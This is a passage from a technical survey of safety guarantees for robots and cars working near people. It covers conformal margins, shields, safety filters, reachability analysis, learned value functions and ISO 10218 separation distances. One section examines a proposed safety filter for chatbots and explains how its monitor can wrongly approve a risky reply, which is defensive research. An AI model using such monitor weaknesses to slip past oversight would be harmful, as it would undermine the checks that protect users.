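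The safety calculation is optimistic too. The planner requires a collision probability of at most 1%, but it checks only the riskiest single moment, not the whole flight. A flight with twenty independent moments of 0.9% risk each would pass, although its total risk is about 17%. Fisac and colleagues argue that the risks at neighbouring moments are strongly related, which makes the true total smaller, and that the drone can replan as the danger grows. Both points are reasonable, but they leave the 1% as a planning threshold rather than a proven limit on the flight's total risk.

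### Margins from past prediction errors

Conformal prediction needs no correct model of the person. It takes any predictor and sets the safety margin according to how wrong that predictor has been before. Suppose the designer has recorded 99 handovers and noted, for each, the greatest distance between the predicted and actual positions of the hand. To cover 90% of new handovers (α = 10%), the designer sorts the N = 99 errors and takes number

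k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉ = ⌈100 × 0.9⌉ = 90

The brackets mean "round up". If the 90th smallest error is 12 centimetres, the arm stays an extra 12 centimetres away from the predicted path. The next error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has at least a 90% chance of being 12 centimetres or less. A bad predictor leads to a larger margin, but the guarantee still holds.

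The argument requires the 100 errors to be *exchangeable*, which means that shuffling their order would not change their joint probabilities. Errors from independent handovers under constant conditions are exchangeable. If the worker speeds up during the shift, the errors are no longer exchangeable, because the latest error will tend to be among the largest.

Even with exchangeable data, the 90% is an average over everyone the data represent. If nine workers in ten move predictably and the tenth does not, the margin could fail for the tenth worker almost every time.

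### A robot that adjusts its margin among pedestrians

Gonzales and colleagues apply conformal risk control, a method related to conformal prediction, to a robot that has to pass pedestrians. Conformal prediction limits how often an error exceeds the margin. Conformal risk control can instead limit the average of any suitable loss, and here the loss is the amount by which the error exceeds the margin.

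The robot checks each action with a control barrier function, which limits how quickly the robot may approach the edge of the safe region. (The section on enforcing constraints explains these functions.) The check produces a number B that must not be negative. Since B depends on the person's next movement, the robot can only calculate a predicted value B̂. The loss for a margin λ is

L(λ) = max(0, |B − B̂| − λ)

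In simulated encounters, a program finds the smallest margin λ that keeps the average loss, plus a correction for limited data, at or below a chosen level α. It gives more weight to recent steps because successive moments of an encounter are not exchangeable. A small neural network then learns which margin suits each situation. During operation, the network supplies λ at every step, and the robot takes the action closest to its preferred one that satisfies B̂ ≥ λ.

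The theorem states that the robot will still be at a safe distance after the next step with probability at least 1 − γ, if it starts the step safely and adds a further margin

ε = (α + β) / γ

Here β is a measure of how far the data are from exchangeable, not the confidence from the Boltzmann model. Gonzales and colleagues acknowledge that β is difficult to calculate. The formula comes from Markov's inequality, by which a loss that averages at most α + β exceeds ε with probability at most (α + β)/ε. Halving the permitted probability of failure therefore doubles the extra margin.

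The guarantee covers one step of a tenth of a second. An eight-second encounter has 80 steps, so if the steps were independent, a 99% guarantee for each step would allow a violation in 55% of encounters.

The team ran 100 simulated head-on encounters with one person, who passed on the left or right at random. They also ran 500 simulations in a crowd, 100 for each of five routes. The safe distance was one metre, and a violation did not have to end in a collision. The table compares an ordinary barrier function, which ignores uncertainty about people, with a fixed conformal margin and the adjustable one:

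| | Collisions | Safety violations | Goal reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person: ordinary barrier | 16% | 57% | 100% |
| One person: fixed margin | 0% | 1% | 14% |
| One person: adjustable margin | 2% | 15% | 78% |
| Crowd: ordinary barrier | 38.8% | 81.4% | 96.4% |
| Crowd: fixed margin | 10.2% | 49.0% | 31.6% |
| Crowd: adjustable margin | 3.0% | 53.2% | 84.8% |

The fixed margin prevented every collision with a single person, but it was so conservative that the robot reached its goal in only 14 of 100 runs. The adjustable margin recovered most of the lost performance and also led to fewer collisions in the crowd.

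The robot missed its 99% target, which Gonzales and colleagues attribute to errors in the network's margins. They also expect the method to do worse among people who behave differently from those in the training data. People may behave differently around a robot, and the model behind the simulated crowd was trained on recordings of pedestrians with no robot among them.

### When people react to the robot

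When people change their behaviour in response to a robot, they break exchangeability, and collecting more data does not automatically fix this. If the 12-centimetre margin lets the arm move faster than it did during the 99 recorded handovers, workers may pull back sooner or hesitate, and the next error would then no longer belong in the same ranking as the recorded errors. The designer can record 99 new handovers and recalculate the margin, but the new margin changes the arm's movements, and the workers may react again.

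*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates the effect with a simulated car and a pedestrian who moves away from it. The car's predictor assumes that the pedestrian keeps walking. With the margin calibrated once, without the interaction, the share of pedestrian paths inside the predicted region fell to nearly zero, against a target of 90%. Recalibrating after every change of plan also gave almost no coverage at first, and coverage recovered only once the margin had settled. Leaving the predicted region does not necessarily lead to a collision, since this pedestrian leaves it by avoiding the car, but the 90% figure no longer described how often the pedestrian stayed inside the region.

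Their remedy adds an allowance for the next reaction:

new margin = margin from the latest data + b × change in the robot's plan

The constant b limits how far a person's path can shift for a given change in the robot's control inputs. The size of that change depends in turn on the new margin, so the two have to be solved together. If the plan changes at most in proportion to the margin, a single number κ, which must be less than 1, describes the whole loop. Whenever the latest data allow a smaller margin q than the current margin r, the solution is

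new margin = (q + κr) / (1 + κ)

With r = 2 metres, q = 0.8 and κ = 0.25, the new margin is 1.04 metres. The robot therefore gets closer to people in stages, and the margin at each stage allows for their reaction to the next plan. In the car simulation, with 1,000 runs per stage, the margin settled at about 0.78 metres and coverage stayed at the target.

This guarantees at least 90% safe runs at each stage, with 95% confidence in the calibration data. It requires a valid value for b and a first margin already known to be safe. It also assumes that people always react to the same plan in the same way. A worker who gradually loses their fear of the arm violates that assumption even if the arm's plan never changes.

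In a second test, a drone flew among five others, and its margin shrank from 8 metres to about 1 metre. That test is weak evidence about safety, because every method avoided all collisions and the other drones had learned to keep clear.

*Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) simulates how people would respond to each plan the robot considers and recalculates the margin from those responses. This avoids the long warm-up needed by methods that adapt during operation, but the margin is only as reliable as the simulation.

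### Safety if the person tries to avoid a crash

A designer can also leave most of the person's behaviour open and assume only what the person will do when a collision threatens. Inala, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Human-Interactive Control via Shielding*, call the resulting guarantee "safety modulo fault". It rests on three assumptions, which they illustrate with a human driver and a robot car:

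- The driver always puts avoiding a collision above every other aim.
- The driver allows for the robot's backup action, such as braking in a straight line.
- If the driver cannot be sure of avoiding a collision, the driver takes some action from a stated backup set, such as braking at a minimum rate while steering in any direction within limits.

Before each action, a program computes every position the two cars could reach if the robot braked after that action and the driver used any of the backup actions. If both cars always come to rest without touching, the robot may take the action. Otherwise it brakes immediately. The program may overestimate the set of reachable positions, which can cause unnecessary braking, but it never leaves one out. Inala and colleagues prove that a robot which starts at rest in a safe position will never collide with a driver who meets the assumptions.

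Here the designer specifies only the emergency actions, whereas responsibility-sensitive safety, a set of rules for automated cars, specifies which actions a car may take in each kind of situation.

The researchers tested the method on merging, crossing an intersection and turning left across traffic. They assumed that other drivers would brake at least half as hard as the robot's own backup braking. The robot's main controller ignored other drivers and headed straight for its goal. In 100 simulations of each task, the shielded robot never crashed. A hand-built controller that predicted the other car's path was much slower and crashed in some runs.

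They then asked 18 people to drive the other car with a keyboard, putting safety first but trying to reach their goal before the robot. This time the shielded robot was involved in some unsafe runs, and the hand-built controller was somewhat safer, though slower. If the program worked as the theorem requires, at least one assumption must have failed in those runs. For example, a participant might have braked too gently. The researchers had chosen the most aggressive settings that were still safe with the simulated drivers, and they suggest more cautious settings based on data from real drivers.

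The choice of backup action also matters, because braking to a halt is a poor one on a motorway or in the middle of an intersection. In further simulations, the robot's backup action was to pull over to the side of the road or to clear the intersection before stopping. The robot did not crash with either action. The robot that had to clear the intersection took slightly longer to reach its goal than one that was allowed to stop there.

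### Advice that limits the person as little as possible

Sometimes the machine has no safe strategy unless the person cooperates. Tumova and colleagues list several remedies: revising the requirement, minimising how badly the machine violates it, giving the machine new abilities, or adding assumptions. In *Synthesizing least-limiting guidelines for safety of semi-autonomous systems*, Tumova and Dimarogonas (2015) take the last approach, computing the assumptions and giving them to the person as advice.

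In one example, a person and a robot assemble products from the same pieces at a workbench, and they must never handle the same middle piece at once. The robot can avoid pieces that the person holds, but it can't stop the person from reaching for a piece in its gripper. One solution is to give each of them a separate stage of the assembly. A milder one is only to advise the person not to reach for a piece the robot is holding. Similarly, "never cross the street" would protect pedestrians from a car, but "don't cross when the car is close" leaves them far more freedom.

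The method treats the work as a game with a finite number of states, in which the person and the robot take turns:

1. Mark every unsafe state.
2. Mark every other state from which all available actions lead to a marked state, and repeat until nothing changes.
3. Advise the person against every action that leads to a marked state.

If the starting state is marked, no advice can keep the system safe. Otherwise, the advice from the third step is enough, as long as the robot also avoids the marked states. Tumova and Dimarogonas call this hard advice, because ignoring it makes an unsafe state unavoidable.

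Hard advice alone isn't always the least restrictive. Restriction here means the average number of actions forbidden on each of the person's turns, over a long run and for the person's most unfavourable choices. Suppose a worker who starts at the near tray must avoid one reach on every turn, while the far tray needs no further rules. Advice to start at the far tray forbids one choice at the beginning and nothing afterwards, so over 1,000 turns the average falls from 1 to 0.001.

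The advice to use the far tray is *soft*. If the worker ignores it, the system can still be safe, and the program switches to the stricter advice for the near tray. This tolerance is useful because people will not follow every instruction.

However, the measure counts every prohibition equally, so a ban on scratching one's nose weighs as much as a ban on leaving the bench. The search also compares all the ways of adding soft advice to the hard advice, and 20 optional prohibitions already give more than a million combinations. The work is purely theoretical and does not address how the person would receive the advice. A rule that changes with every step of the assembly may be the least restrictive by this measure but impossible to follow at working speed.

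### Whether these assumptions shift the burden onto people

Safety modulo fault and computed advice both require the person to act in a certain way, which the person may never have agreed to do. A designer could make almost any machine "safe" by assuming that people will get out of its way. If someone doesn't, the guarantee still holds, and the accident looks like that person's mistake. The assumptions behind Boeing's MCAS software had a similar effect, because the safety case relied on pilots responding quickly.

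Inala and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They say that "fault" only marks cases outside their model and does not blame the driver, and that the designer is responsible for choosing assumptions that reasonable drivers meet. This does not establish whether people actually meet those assumptions.

The main reply is that a machine which assumes nothing may be unable to act. Against a driver who was trying to crash, a robot car would have to keep an enormous distance or stay parked. Even the drone of Fisac and colleagues, which they make responsible for keeping its distance, could not escape a determined pursuer, since it flies at 0.25 metres per second in each direction and people walk at about 1. Some assumption is unavoidable, so the useful question is how often people break it. For any failure,

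Pr(failure) ≤ Pr(assumption broken) + Pr(failure while the assumption holds)

A perfect conditional proof makes the last term zero but gives no information about the first. If the advice at the bench matters ten times per shift and the worker follows it 99.5% of the time, the worker will break it about 11 times over 220 shifts, and the proof covers none of those moments. The designer can lower that number with clearer advice or a wider action bound, and can make each lapse less dangerous by limiting the arm's speed and force. A cleaner who walks past the bench has never heard the advice, so the arm also needs a bound that does not depend on the advice.

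## Enforcing the constraint while the system runs

Once the designer has decided which human actions to allow for, the machine still has to respect the constraint at every step, whatever its task policy proposes. A safety filter enforces this. It sits between the task policy and the motors, lets most actions through and changes those that could make a later failure unavoidable. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, show that many designs share the same three parts:

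- The *fallback policy* aims only to avoid failure, for example by braking to a halt.
- The *monitor* checks whether the fallback policy would still succeed after the proposed action.
- The *intervention rule* determines what the machine does when an action fails the check. The simplest rule is to take the fallback policy's action instead.

We can prove by induction that this works. Suppose the fallback policy would succeed from the current state. If the proposed action passes the check, the fallback policy will still succeed afterwards. If the action fails the check, the machine takes the first step of the fallback policy instead, and the rest of that policy will still succeed. Either way, the machine can still avoid failure from the next state, and the same argument applies there. The system therefore never enters the failure set, provided it starts in a state where the fallback policy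 works and people stay within the assumed bound. The machine may never use the fallback policy, just as a driver who keeps enough distance may never have to brake hard.

The proof holds for any task policy, including a neural network or a person, so engineers can change the task without repeating the safety analysis. The monitor can wrongly reject harmless actions, which only reduces performance, but the induction fails if it passes a dangerous one.

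### Finding the safe set on a grid

The better the fallback policy, the less often the filter has to intervene. To find the best one, engineers use the safety value function, which is the smallest margin to failure over a whole run when the machine acts as well as possible and the human takes the most dangerous allowed actions:

V(s) = max over πₘ, min over πₕ, min over t of g(sₜ)

The margin g is negative in the failure set, as before. The safe set contains every state with V(s) ≥ 0. Nobody can check infinitely long runs one by one, but the smallest margin of a run is either the margin now or the smallest margin from the next step onwards. This gives a recursion:

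V(s) = min{ g(s), max over aₘ min over aₕ V(f(s, aₘ, aₕ)) }

Suppose a robot drives along a corridor towards a person. The state is the gap between them, in cells, and the robot's speed, from 0 to 3 cells per step. At each step the robot can change its speed by at most 1. The gap then shrinks by the new speed, plus 0 or 1 for the person's movement. The robot fails if it touches the person while moving, so the margin is the gap minus 1 at any speed above zero. A stopped robot cannot fail, so its margin can be any large number, such as 100.

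A program starts with V = g and applies the recursion until nothing changes. Each pass looks one step further ahead and may raise the smallest gap that counts as safe:

| Steps looked ahead | Speed 1 | Speed 2 | Speed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 6 |

At speed 1, the robot can stop at once, so a gap of 1 cell is enough. At speed 2, it can only slow to speed 1, and the gap may shrink by 2 in the meantime, so it needs 1 + 2 = 3 cells. At speed 3, it likewise needs 3 + 3 = 6 cells. If the person is certain to stand still, the smallest safe gaps are only 1, 2 and 4 cells.

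For a moving robot, V turns out to be the gap minus the smallest safe gap. Suppose the gap is 7 and the speed is 2. The monitor compares the three possible actions:

| New speed | Gap if the person steps forward | Smallest safe gap | V | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 | −3 | Forbidden |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 | Allowed |
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 | Allowed |

A filter that assumed a motionless person would allow the robot to speed up, because that would leave a gap of exactly 4. If the person did take a step, the gap would be 3 at speed 3, and the robot would hit them even if they never moved again. A filter that starts with a narrow bound on human behaviour and widens it after seeing someone move can fail in the same way, because the robot may already be outside the new safe set. Hsu and colleagues note that such filters usually can't guarantee safety for all time unless the designer adds further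 assumptions about people.

The example also shows why the definition of failure has to exclude contact with a stopped robot. A person starting at any distance can walk into a stopped robot, and this robot cannot back away. If such contact counted as failure, V would be negative everywhere and the safe set would be empty. Because it doesn't count, the designer has to ensure by other means that a stopped robot is harmless, for instance by covering a hot tool.

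The filter also needs up-to-date measurements. If the reading of 7 cells is one step old and the robot has been moving at speed 2, the true gap may be only 4. Holding speed could then reduce it to 1, two cells less than the robot needs. The requirements for a filter listed in *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, include fresh state estimates with justified error bounds and corrective actions that the machine can carry out.

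### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Real robots move continuously, and Hamilton-Jacobi reachability extends the same calculation to continuous motion. As the steps become shorter, the recursion turns into a differential equation:

min{ g(x) − V, H − ∂V/∂τ } = 0

H = max over u, min over d of ∇V · f(x, u, d)

Here x is the state, u is the machine's command and d is the human's action or another disturbance. The function f now gives the rate at which the state changes, and τ is the time remaining. At every point, one of the two terms must be zero. If the first is zero, the margin is at its smallest right now. If the second is zero, V stays constant while both sides make their best moves.

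Solving this equation on a grid gives the strongest result of the methods compared here, because it finds the largest possible safe set and the best fallback policy, up to numerical error. The amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 grid points per variable, three variables require a million points and six require a trillion. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at six continuous variables. An arm with seven joints has 14, an angle and a speed for each joint, not counting any that describe the worker.

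Looking up V during operation is quick, but a change in the surroundings requires a new solution. In *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows*, Jang and Xiao (2026) measured 53 to 248 milliseconds for each new arrangement of obstacles, using a simulated car with three variables.

The simplest filter based on V leaves the task policy alone until the system reaches the edge of the safe set, then overrides it completely. This gives the task policy the most freedom, but if the policy keeps steering the system towards the edge, control can switch rapidly between the policy and the filter. *Safety with Agency* points out that these late, abrupt corrections can also surprise a human driver. The section on dividing control describes that paper's gentler filter.

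### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function h is also non-negative only in safe states, but the filter limits how fast it may fall. In discrete time the condition is

h(next state) ≥ (1 − α) · h(present state), with α between 0 and 1

With α = 1, the filter only has to keep h from becoming negative, so it acts at the last moment. Smaller values make it act earlier. In the corridor, V can serve as h. At speed 2 and α = 1, the robot may hold its speed at a gap of 6 but must brake at 5. With α = 0.5, it must already brake at a gap of 8, because holding speed could reduce h from 5 to 2, which is less than half its current value.

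For continuous motion, the filter chooses the command closest to the proposed one that satisfies the condition:

minimise ‖u − u_task‖² subject to ∇h · f(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x))

Here α is a function that increases with h and is zero at h = 0. If the command enters the equations of motion linearly, this is a quadratic programme, which a computer can usually solve within a control cycle. The result is a gradual correction instead of a sudden override.

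Finding a valid h is the hard part. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) explains that distance alone is not enough, because motors and brakes have limits. Suppose the corridor robot used h = gap − 1. At speed 3 and a gap of 3, h is 2, but after the hardest possible braking the gap may be 0 and h is −1. The filter would then have no permitted action to choose. Existing methods for constructing barrier functions tend to work only for restricted types of system, and the resulting functions usually protect a smaller safe set than V does.

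### Filters that simulate the fallback policy

A filter can avoid storing a function over all states by simulating the fallback policy from the current state. In model predictive shielding, the program simulates the proposed action and then the fallback policy, and checks that the system reaches a known safe condition, such as standing still, without failing on the way. If the human's actions are uncertain, the program has to compute every state the system could reach. The shield that Inala and colleagues tested with human drivers works this way.

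Other predictive filters search for a whole plan that starts as close as possible to the proposed action and ends in a known safe set. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (2021) applies this idea to autonomous and assisted racing cars. If the search fails, the filter can continue with the last plan it found.

These filters can be cautious regardless of the person, because they check whether the fallback policy is safe, even though the task policy might be safe when the fallback is not. Suppose a car is about to enter a junction and its fallback policy is to brake. Braking a tenth of a second from now would leave it standing in the path of other traffic, so model predictive shielding stops it from entering, even if it could easily drive through.

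A method called gatekeeper reduces this problem by also checking whether the system can safely switch to the fallback policy later. It would find, for example, that the car can drive on for two seconds and brake safely beyond the junction. Kim, Menon and colleagues prove that gatekeeper lets the task policy act in every state where model predictive shielding does, and possibly in more. However, it has to simulate more candidate plans, and its result depends on how far ahead it searches.

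### Shields built from temporal logic

Some requirements concern the order of events, which a distance margin cannot express. Temporal logic adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. At the bench, a rule might be

always (hand in casing ⇒ gripper still)

A designer might instead write that whenever a hand is in the casing, the gripper stays still *until* the hand has left. But in linear temporal logic, as Tumova and colleagues define it, "until" also requires that the hand eventually leave. A worker who never removed the hand would then violate the rule, and the robot could do nothing to prevent it.

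To build a shield, a program turns the rule and a model of the system into a game between the machine and its surroundings. It then removes every machine action that would let the surroundings force a violation. The corridor calculation is a small game of this kind. Rules about the order of events also require memory. If the gripper may open only after the worker has pressed a button, each state must also record whether the worker has pressed it, which doubles the number of states. Ten independent rules of this kind multiply that number by 1,024.

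For linear temporal logic on a finite model, a program can in principle always determine whether a suitable policy exists. Signal temporal logic handles continuous measurements and deadlines, such as "the arm stops within 0.3 seconds", but whether a suitable policy exists is then generally undecidable, so no program can solve every case. Signal temporal logic also gives each run a score for how well it satisfies a formula. For "always g ≥ 0", the score is the smallest value of g during the run, so the safety value function is the best score the machine can guarantee.

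### Choosing between the methods

All four guarantees in the table depend on the model of the machine and the stated bound on human actions.

| Method | Guarantee | Computing cost | Size of problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamilton-Jacobi reachability on a grid | No failure from any state in the largest possible safe set | Very high beforehand, low during operation | About six continuous variables |
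| Control barrier function | No failure from a safe set that is usually smaller | A small optimisation at every step | No fixed limit, but a valid function is hard to find for complex systems |
| Predictive filter | No failure from states where the fallback policy passes the check | Simulation or optimisation at every step | Often more variables than a grid allows, but each check must finish in time |
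| Temporal-logic shield | Every run of the discrete model obeys the rule | High beforehand, low during operation | Limited by the number of states and the complexity of the rule |

The grid is clearly the best choice for the corridor robot. For an arm with 14 variables, a predictive filter is often more practical, because a braking policy is easier to write than a barrier function. A designer can also combine methods, using a shield to enforce the order of tasks and a faster filter to enforce distances.

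Filters for physical actions also need a sufficiently accurate model of how the system moves. Kim, Chen and colleagues argue that robots in unstructured places such as homes often lack one.

### Safe motion without online optimisation

Tiwari, Nath and Prakash (2026), in *SafeDMPs*, replace the optimisation at every step with a formula. The robot first learns a movement from one demonstration and stores it as a *dynamic movement primitive*, which pulls the gripper towards its goal like a damped spring. The method then surrounds the planned path with a tube that bends around obstacles. If e is the gripper's position across the tube, from −1 at one wall to 1 at the other, the force that pushes it back towards the middle depends on

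ε = ln((1 + e) / (1 − e))

This is 0 in the middle, 1.1 halfway to the wall and 2.9 nine tenths of the way there. It grows without limit as the gripper approaches the wall, which is why the theory can guarantee that the gripper stays inside.

Tiwari and colleagues compared the method with a learned controller that uses a control barrier function. Their simulated arm updated its command 200 times a second, which leaves 5 milliseconds for each calculation:

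| Time per control step | Barrier-function controller | SafeDMPs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary code | 321 ms | 0.10 ms | About 3,100 |
| Compiled code | 1.8 ms | 0.037 ms | About 49 |

The new method is much faster in both cases, but most of the difference in the first row arises because the older controller's code was not compiled. Once compiled, that controller also finishes within 5 milliseconds. It also has to run a neural network, so the comparison doesn't show how much time the optimisation alone takes. The extra speed would matter most on a slow processor or at a much higher control rate. SafeDMPs took longer to recover after avoiding an obstacle (0.63 seconds, compared with 0.41).

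The safety claim is weaker in practice than in theory. The published algorithm cuts e off at ±0.99, so ε never exceeds about 5.3 and the force at the wall is finite. The formula also leaves out the limits of the arm's motors, even though the corridor problem was difficult only because braking was limited. The tests with moving obstacles used constant velocities, but a worker's hand can stop, turn or speed up. Before using the method near people, a designer would need to show that the arm can follow the tube for every hand movement within the assumed bound.

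### The human-AI safety game

Bajcsy and Fisac extend the safety filter from robots to other AI systems, including chatbots. A chatbot has no position or speed to track, so they use its internal state z, which could be the network's encoding of the conversation so far. The machine's actions are its replies, and the human's actions include typing a message or buying something online.

The safety value function has the same form as the robot's, except that z replaces s, an imaginary user picks the most harmful of the allowed actions, and the margin ℓ is negative in the inferred failure set (the states the system classifies as failures). Bajcsy and Fisac suggest training the fallback policy and the imaginary user against each other, since no grid could cover the internal states of a large network. During operation, the monitor would check each proposed reply, and the intervention rule would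 replace or edit any that fail. For example, when the child asks about popcorn, the filter could change "a bowl" to "a microwave-safe bowl".

Their theorem uses the induction to show that, in this setting, if the fallback policy passes the monitor's check at the start, the internal state never enters the inferred failure set, whatever the task policy proposes and whichever allowed actions the user takes. The theorem works with any fallback policy, but the filter has to intervene more often if the policy is poor. Bajcsy and Fisac did not build or test such a filter. The section on language-model assistants discusses filters for AI agents.

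The theorem protects the system's internal picture of the world, not the world itself. If the network has encoded the child's bowl as glass when it is metal, z can stay outside the inferred failure set while the microwave catches fire. To carry the guarantee over to the world, the designer also has to show that

true state is a failure ⇒ z is in the inferred failure set

This is feasible for some robots. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a robot in an unmapped building where nothing else moves. The robot's sensors mark an area as free only if it is certain to be free, and the robot always keeps enough free space to brake. Its map may be incomplete, but any errors only make the robot more cautious. Nobody has an equally clear argument that a language model's internal state includes every danger a user might face.

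The theorem also assumes that the monitor is accurate. In a conversation, the fallback policy might be to warn the user or refuse to continue, and the monitor has to predict whether that would still prevent harm several messages later. Once a user has dangerous instructions, refusing may be too late. The induction relies on every check being correct, so a single wrong approval can lead to a state from which the fallback policy fails.

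A further problem lies in the recursion that Bajcsy and Fisac propose for computing V:

V(z) = max over aₘ min over aₕ min{ ℓ(z), E[V(z′)] }

The next internal state z′ depends on what the system observes, and E averages over those observations. The definition of the safe set, however, requires the system to stay out of the inferred failure set at all times. Suppose a reply leads to a state with value 1 in 90% of cases and to one with value −5 in the other 10%. The average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.4, so the reply passes if the present margin is not negative, even though one time in ten it leads to a state from which the system may be unable to avoid failure.

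This method is meant to be stricter than an average limit, but it has the same weakness. The recursion matches the definition only if the next internal state is certain once both actions are known. A designer could fix this by using the worst possible observation instead of the average, which would give −5 here and reject the reply. The filter would then intervene more often, especially in conversations where almost any observation is possible.

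### When the value function is a trained network

A neural network can approximate V for systems far too large for a grid. *Safety with Agency* cites learned filters for systems with tens and even hundreds of variables. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) describes a filter for small racing cars that takes more than 16,000 input values and worked on new tracks and on a physical car without further training.

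The approximation removes the guarantee because some error always remains. In the well-known DeepReach method, training adjusts the network until it nearly satisfies the Hamilton-Jacobi equation at randomly chosen points. The filter intervenes unnecessarily where the learned value is too low and treats unsafe states as safe where it is too high. Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026) point out in *ConDR* that DeepReach penalises errors in the equation equally in both directions.

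Jang and Xiao prove that the errors can even be on the unsafe side. The true value function often has creases, for example where a robot could pass an obstacle equally well on either side. They show that, without disturbances, a function that has the right starting values and satisfies the equation everywhere except on such creases is never below the true V. Such a function may therefore overstate safety, even though its error in the equation is zero at almost every point a training program could sample.

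Givens and colleagues measured the consequences in a simulated chase between two aircraft. They started each run in a state that a grid calculation had shown to be safe, so a perfect filter would have prevented every collision. Their own method, ConDR, trains the network to err on the low side. The table shows the share of runs that ended in a collision:

| | No filter | DeepReach | ConDR |
|---|---|---|---|
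| Three variables, simple pursuer | 17.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Three variables, trained pursuer | 21.5% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Six variables, simple pursuer | 14.0% | 3.4% | 2.1% |
| Six variables, trained pursuer | 16.0% | 9.8% | 7.8% |

ConDR was safer than DeepReach in every case and intervened about as often. It still failed in nearly 8% of runs in the hardest case, although it rated very few unsafe states as safe. One likely reason is that a last-resort filter lets the aircraft fly up to the edge of the safe set, where small errors matter most. The filter also chooses its evasive action using the slope of the learned function, and the slope can be wrong even where the function correctly separates safe states from unsafe ones.

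A further test by Givens and colleagues shows how much the slope matters. When they left out the part of the training that prevents excessive caution, the network rated every state as unsafe. The filter then controlled the aircraft all the time, and 34.8% of runs ended in a collision, about twice as many as with no filter.

ConDR's theory guarantees that the value function is never too high, but only for an exact solution of its modified equation, which a trained network does not reach. Givens and colleagues therefore used 200,000 random points to estimate a bound on the remaining error. With 99.9% confidence, the error stays below that bound on 99% of the region they sampled. The other 1% could include the states where a person is closest to the machine.

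Jang and Xiao also train their network to stay below the true value, and a single network covers many arrangements of obstacles. In nine simulated settings with a car, it caused no collisions and classified no unsafe states as safe, within the precision of the grid. It failed only in more crowded settings. For a quadrotor drone with ten variables, at most 0.16% of runs ended in a collision, but among dense obstacles the network recognised only 79% of the states known to be safe. Jang and Xiao do not claim formal soundness. Their obstacles stand still, so the results do not cover moving people.

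There are two main ways to regain a guarantee. One is to verify the network itself. *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks* (2025) designs the network so that an optimisation program can check its safety conditions. The other is to use the network only to propose fallback actions and check each one during operation. Hsu and colleagues describe a filter that computes every state that could result from the learned fallback policy and approves an action only if all of them are safe. A badly trained network then causes unnecessary stops, but it cannot cause an unsafe approval as long as the model and the bound on human actions are correct.

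## Setting distances, speeds and forces for robots and cars

The designers of most robots that already work near people follow standards instead of computing a safe set or learning a value function. These standards give short formulas for how far away a person must be, how fast the machine may move and how hard it may press. Each formula is a simple form of robust guarantee because it covers the worst case within an assumed limit on what people do.

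### What the 2025 revision of ISO 10218 covers

ISO 10218 is the international standard for industrial robots. Part 1 is for robot manufacturers, and Part 2 is for integrators, the firms that build robots into working installations. The 2011 edition listed methods for people and robots to share a space but did not detail how to carry them out, as Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*. In 2016, a separate technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, supplied distances and force limits. ISO (2025) then moved most of that content into the new edition of Part 2.

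The annex on separation distances is normative, so anyone who claims to follow the standard must apply it. The annex on contact limits is only informative, so its figures are guidance. However, Hartmann and colleagues point out that integrators who rely on contact limits must now measure the forces and pressures. They must also tell the user which limits, contact areas and masses they assumed.

The standard applies to workplaces where the operators are working adults and the public has restricted access or none. It excludes service robots that the public can reach, household products, medical uses and machines that lift people. It therefore covers the arm at the shared bench, but not the same arm serving coffee in a railway station. A factory open day would also bring in people the standard was not written for.

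### Hand guiding and separation

The new edition describes three ways for people and robots to work together. In *hand guiding*, the operator leads the arm, typically while holding a switch that stops it if the operator lets go or squeezes hard in alarm. The switch protects the operator, but a colleague who leans in from the other side needs separate protection. ISO/TS 15066 had a fourth method, in which the robot stands still under power while someone is in its space. ISO now lists this monitored standstill as a safety function.

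*Speed and separation monitoring* stops the robot before anyone can reach it. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* gives the formula for the smallest permitted distance:

S = Sₕ + Sᵣ + Sₛ + C + Z_d + Z_r

Suppose the robot moves at 1 metre per second, reacts in 0.1 seconds and then takes 0.3 seconds to stop. The person walks towards it at 1.6 metres per second, the default in the specification.

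| Term | Distance it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sₕ | The person's movement until the robot has stopped | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.64 m |
| Sᵣ | The robot's movement before it reacts | 1 × 0.1 = 0.10 m |
| Sₛ | The robot's movement while braking | 0.15 m |
| C + Z_d + Z_r | How far a body part can get past the sensor unnoticed, plus errors in the measured positions of person and robot | 0.30 m |
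| S | Total | 1.19 m |

The person's movement makes up more than half of the total distance, so a designer can reduce the distance most by shortening the robot's stopping time. If the robot moves at half the speed and brakes at the same rate, it stops in 0.15 seconds and the distance falls to 0.79 metres.

Published separation distances can be too short. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) calculates a distance of 0.236 metres for an arm that moves at 5 metres per second and carries its own proximity sensors, before adding the intrusion distance and the uncertainty about the person's position. This total includes a stopping distance of 0.05 metres, but an arm that brakes evenly from 5 metres per second in 0.1 seconds travels 0.25 metres. Correcting the stopping distance raises the total to about 0.44 metres.

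*Safe physical HRI* (2019) notes that 1.6 metres per second is a walking speed, and people can move faster. A worker who lunges at 3 metres per second covers 1.2 metres before the robot in the example stops, and the required distance would be 1.75 metres.

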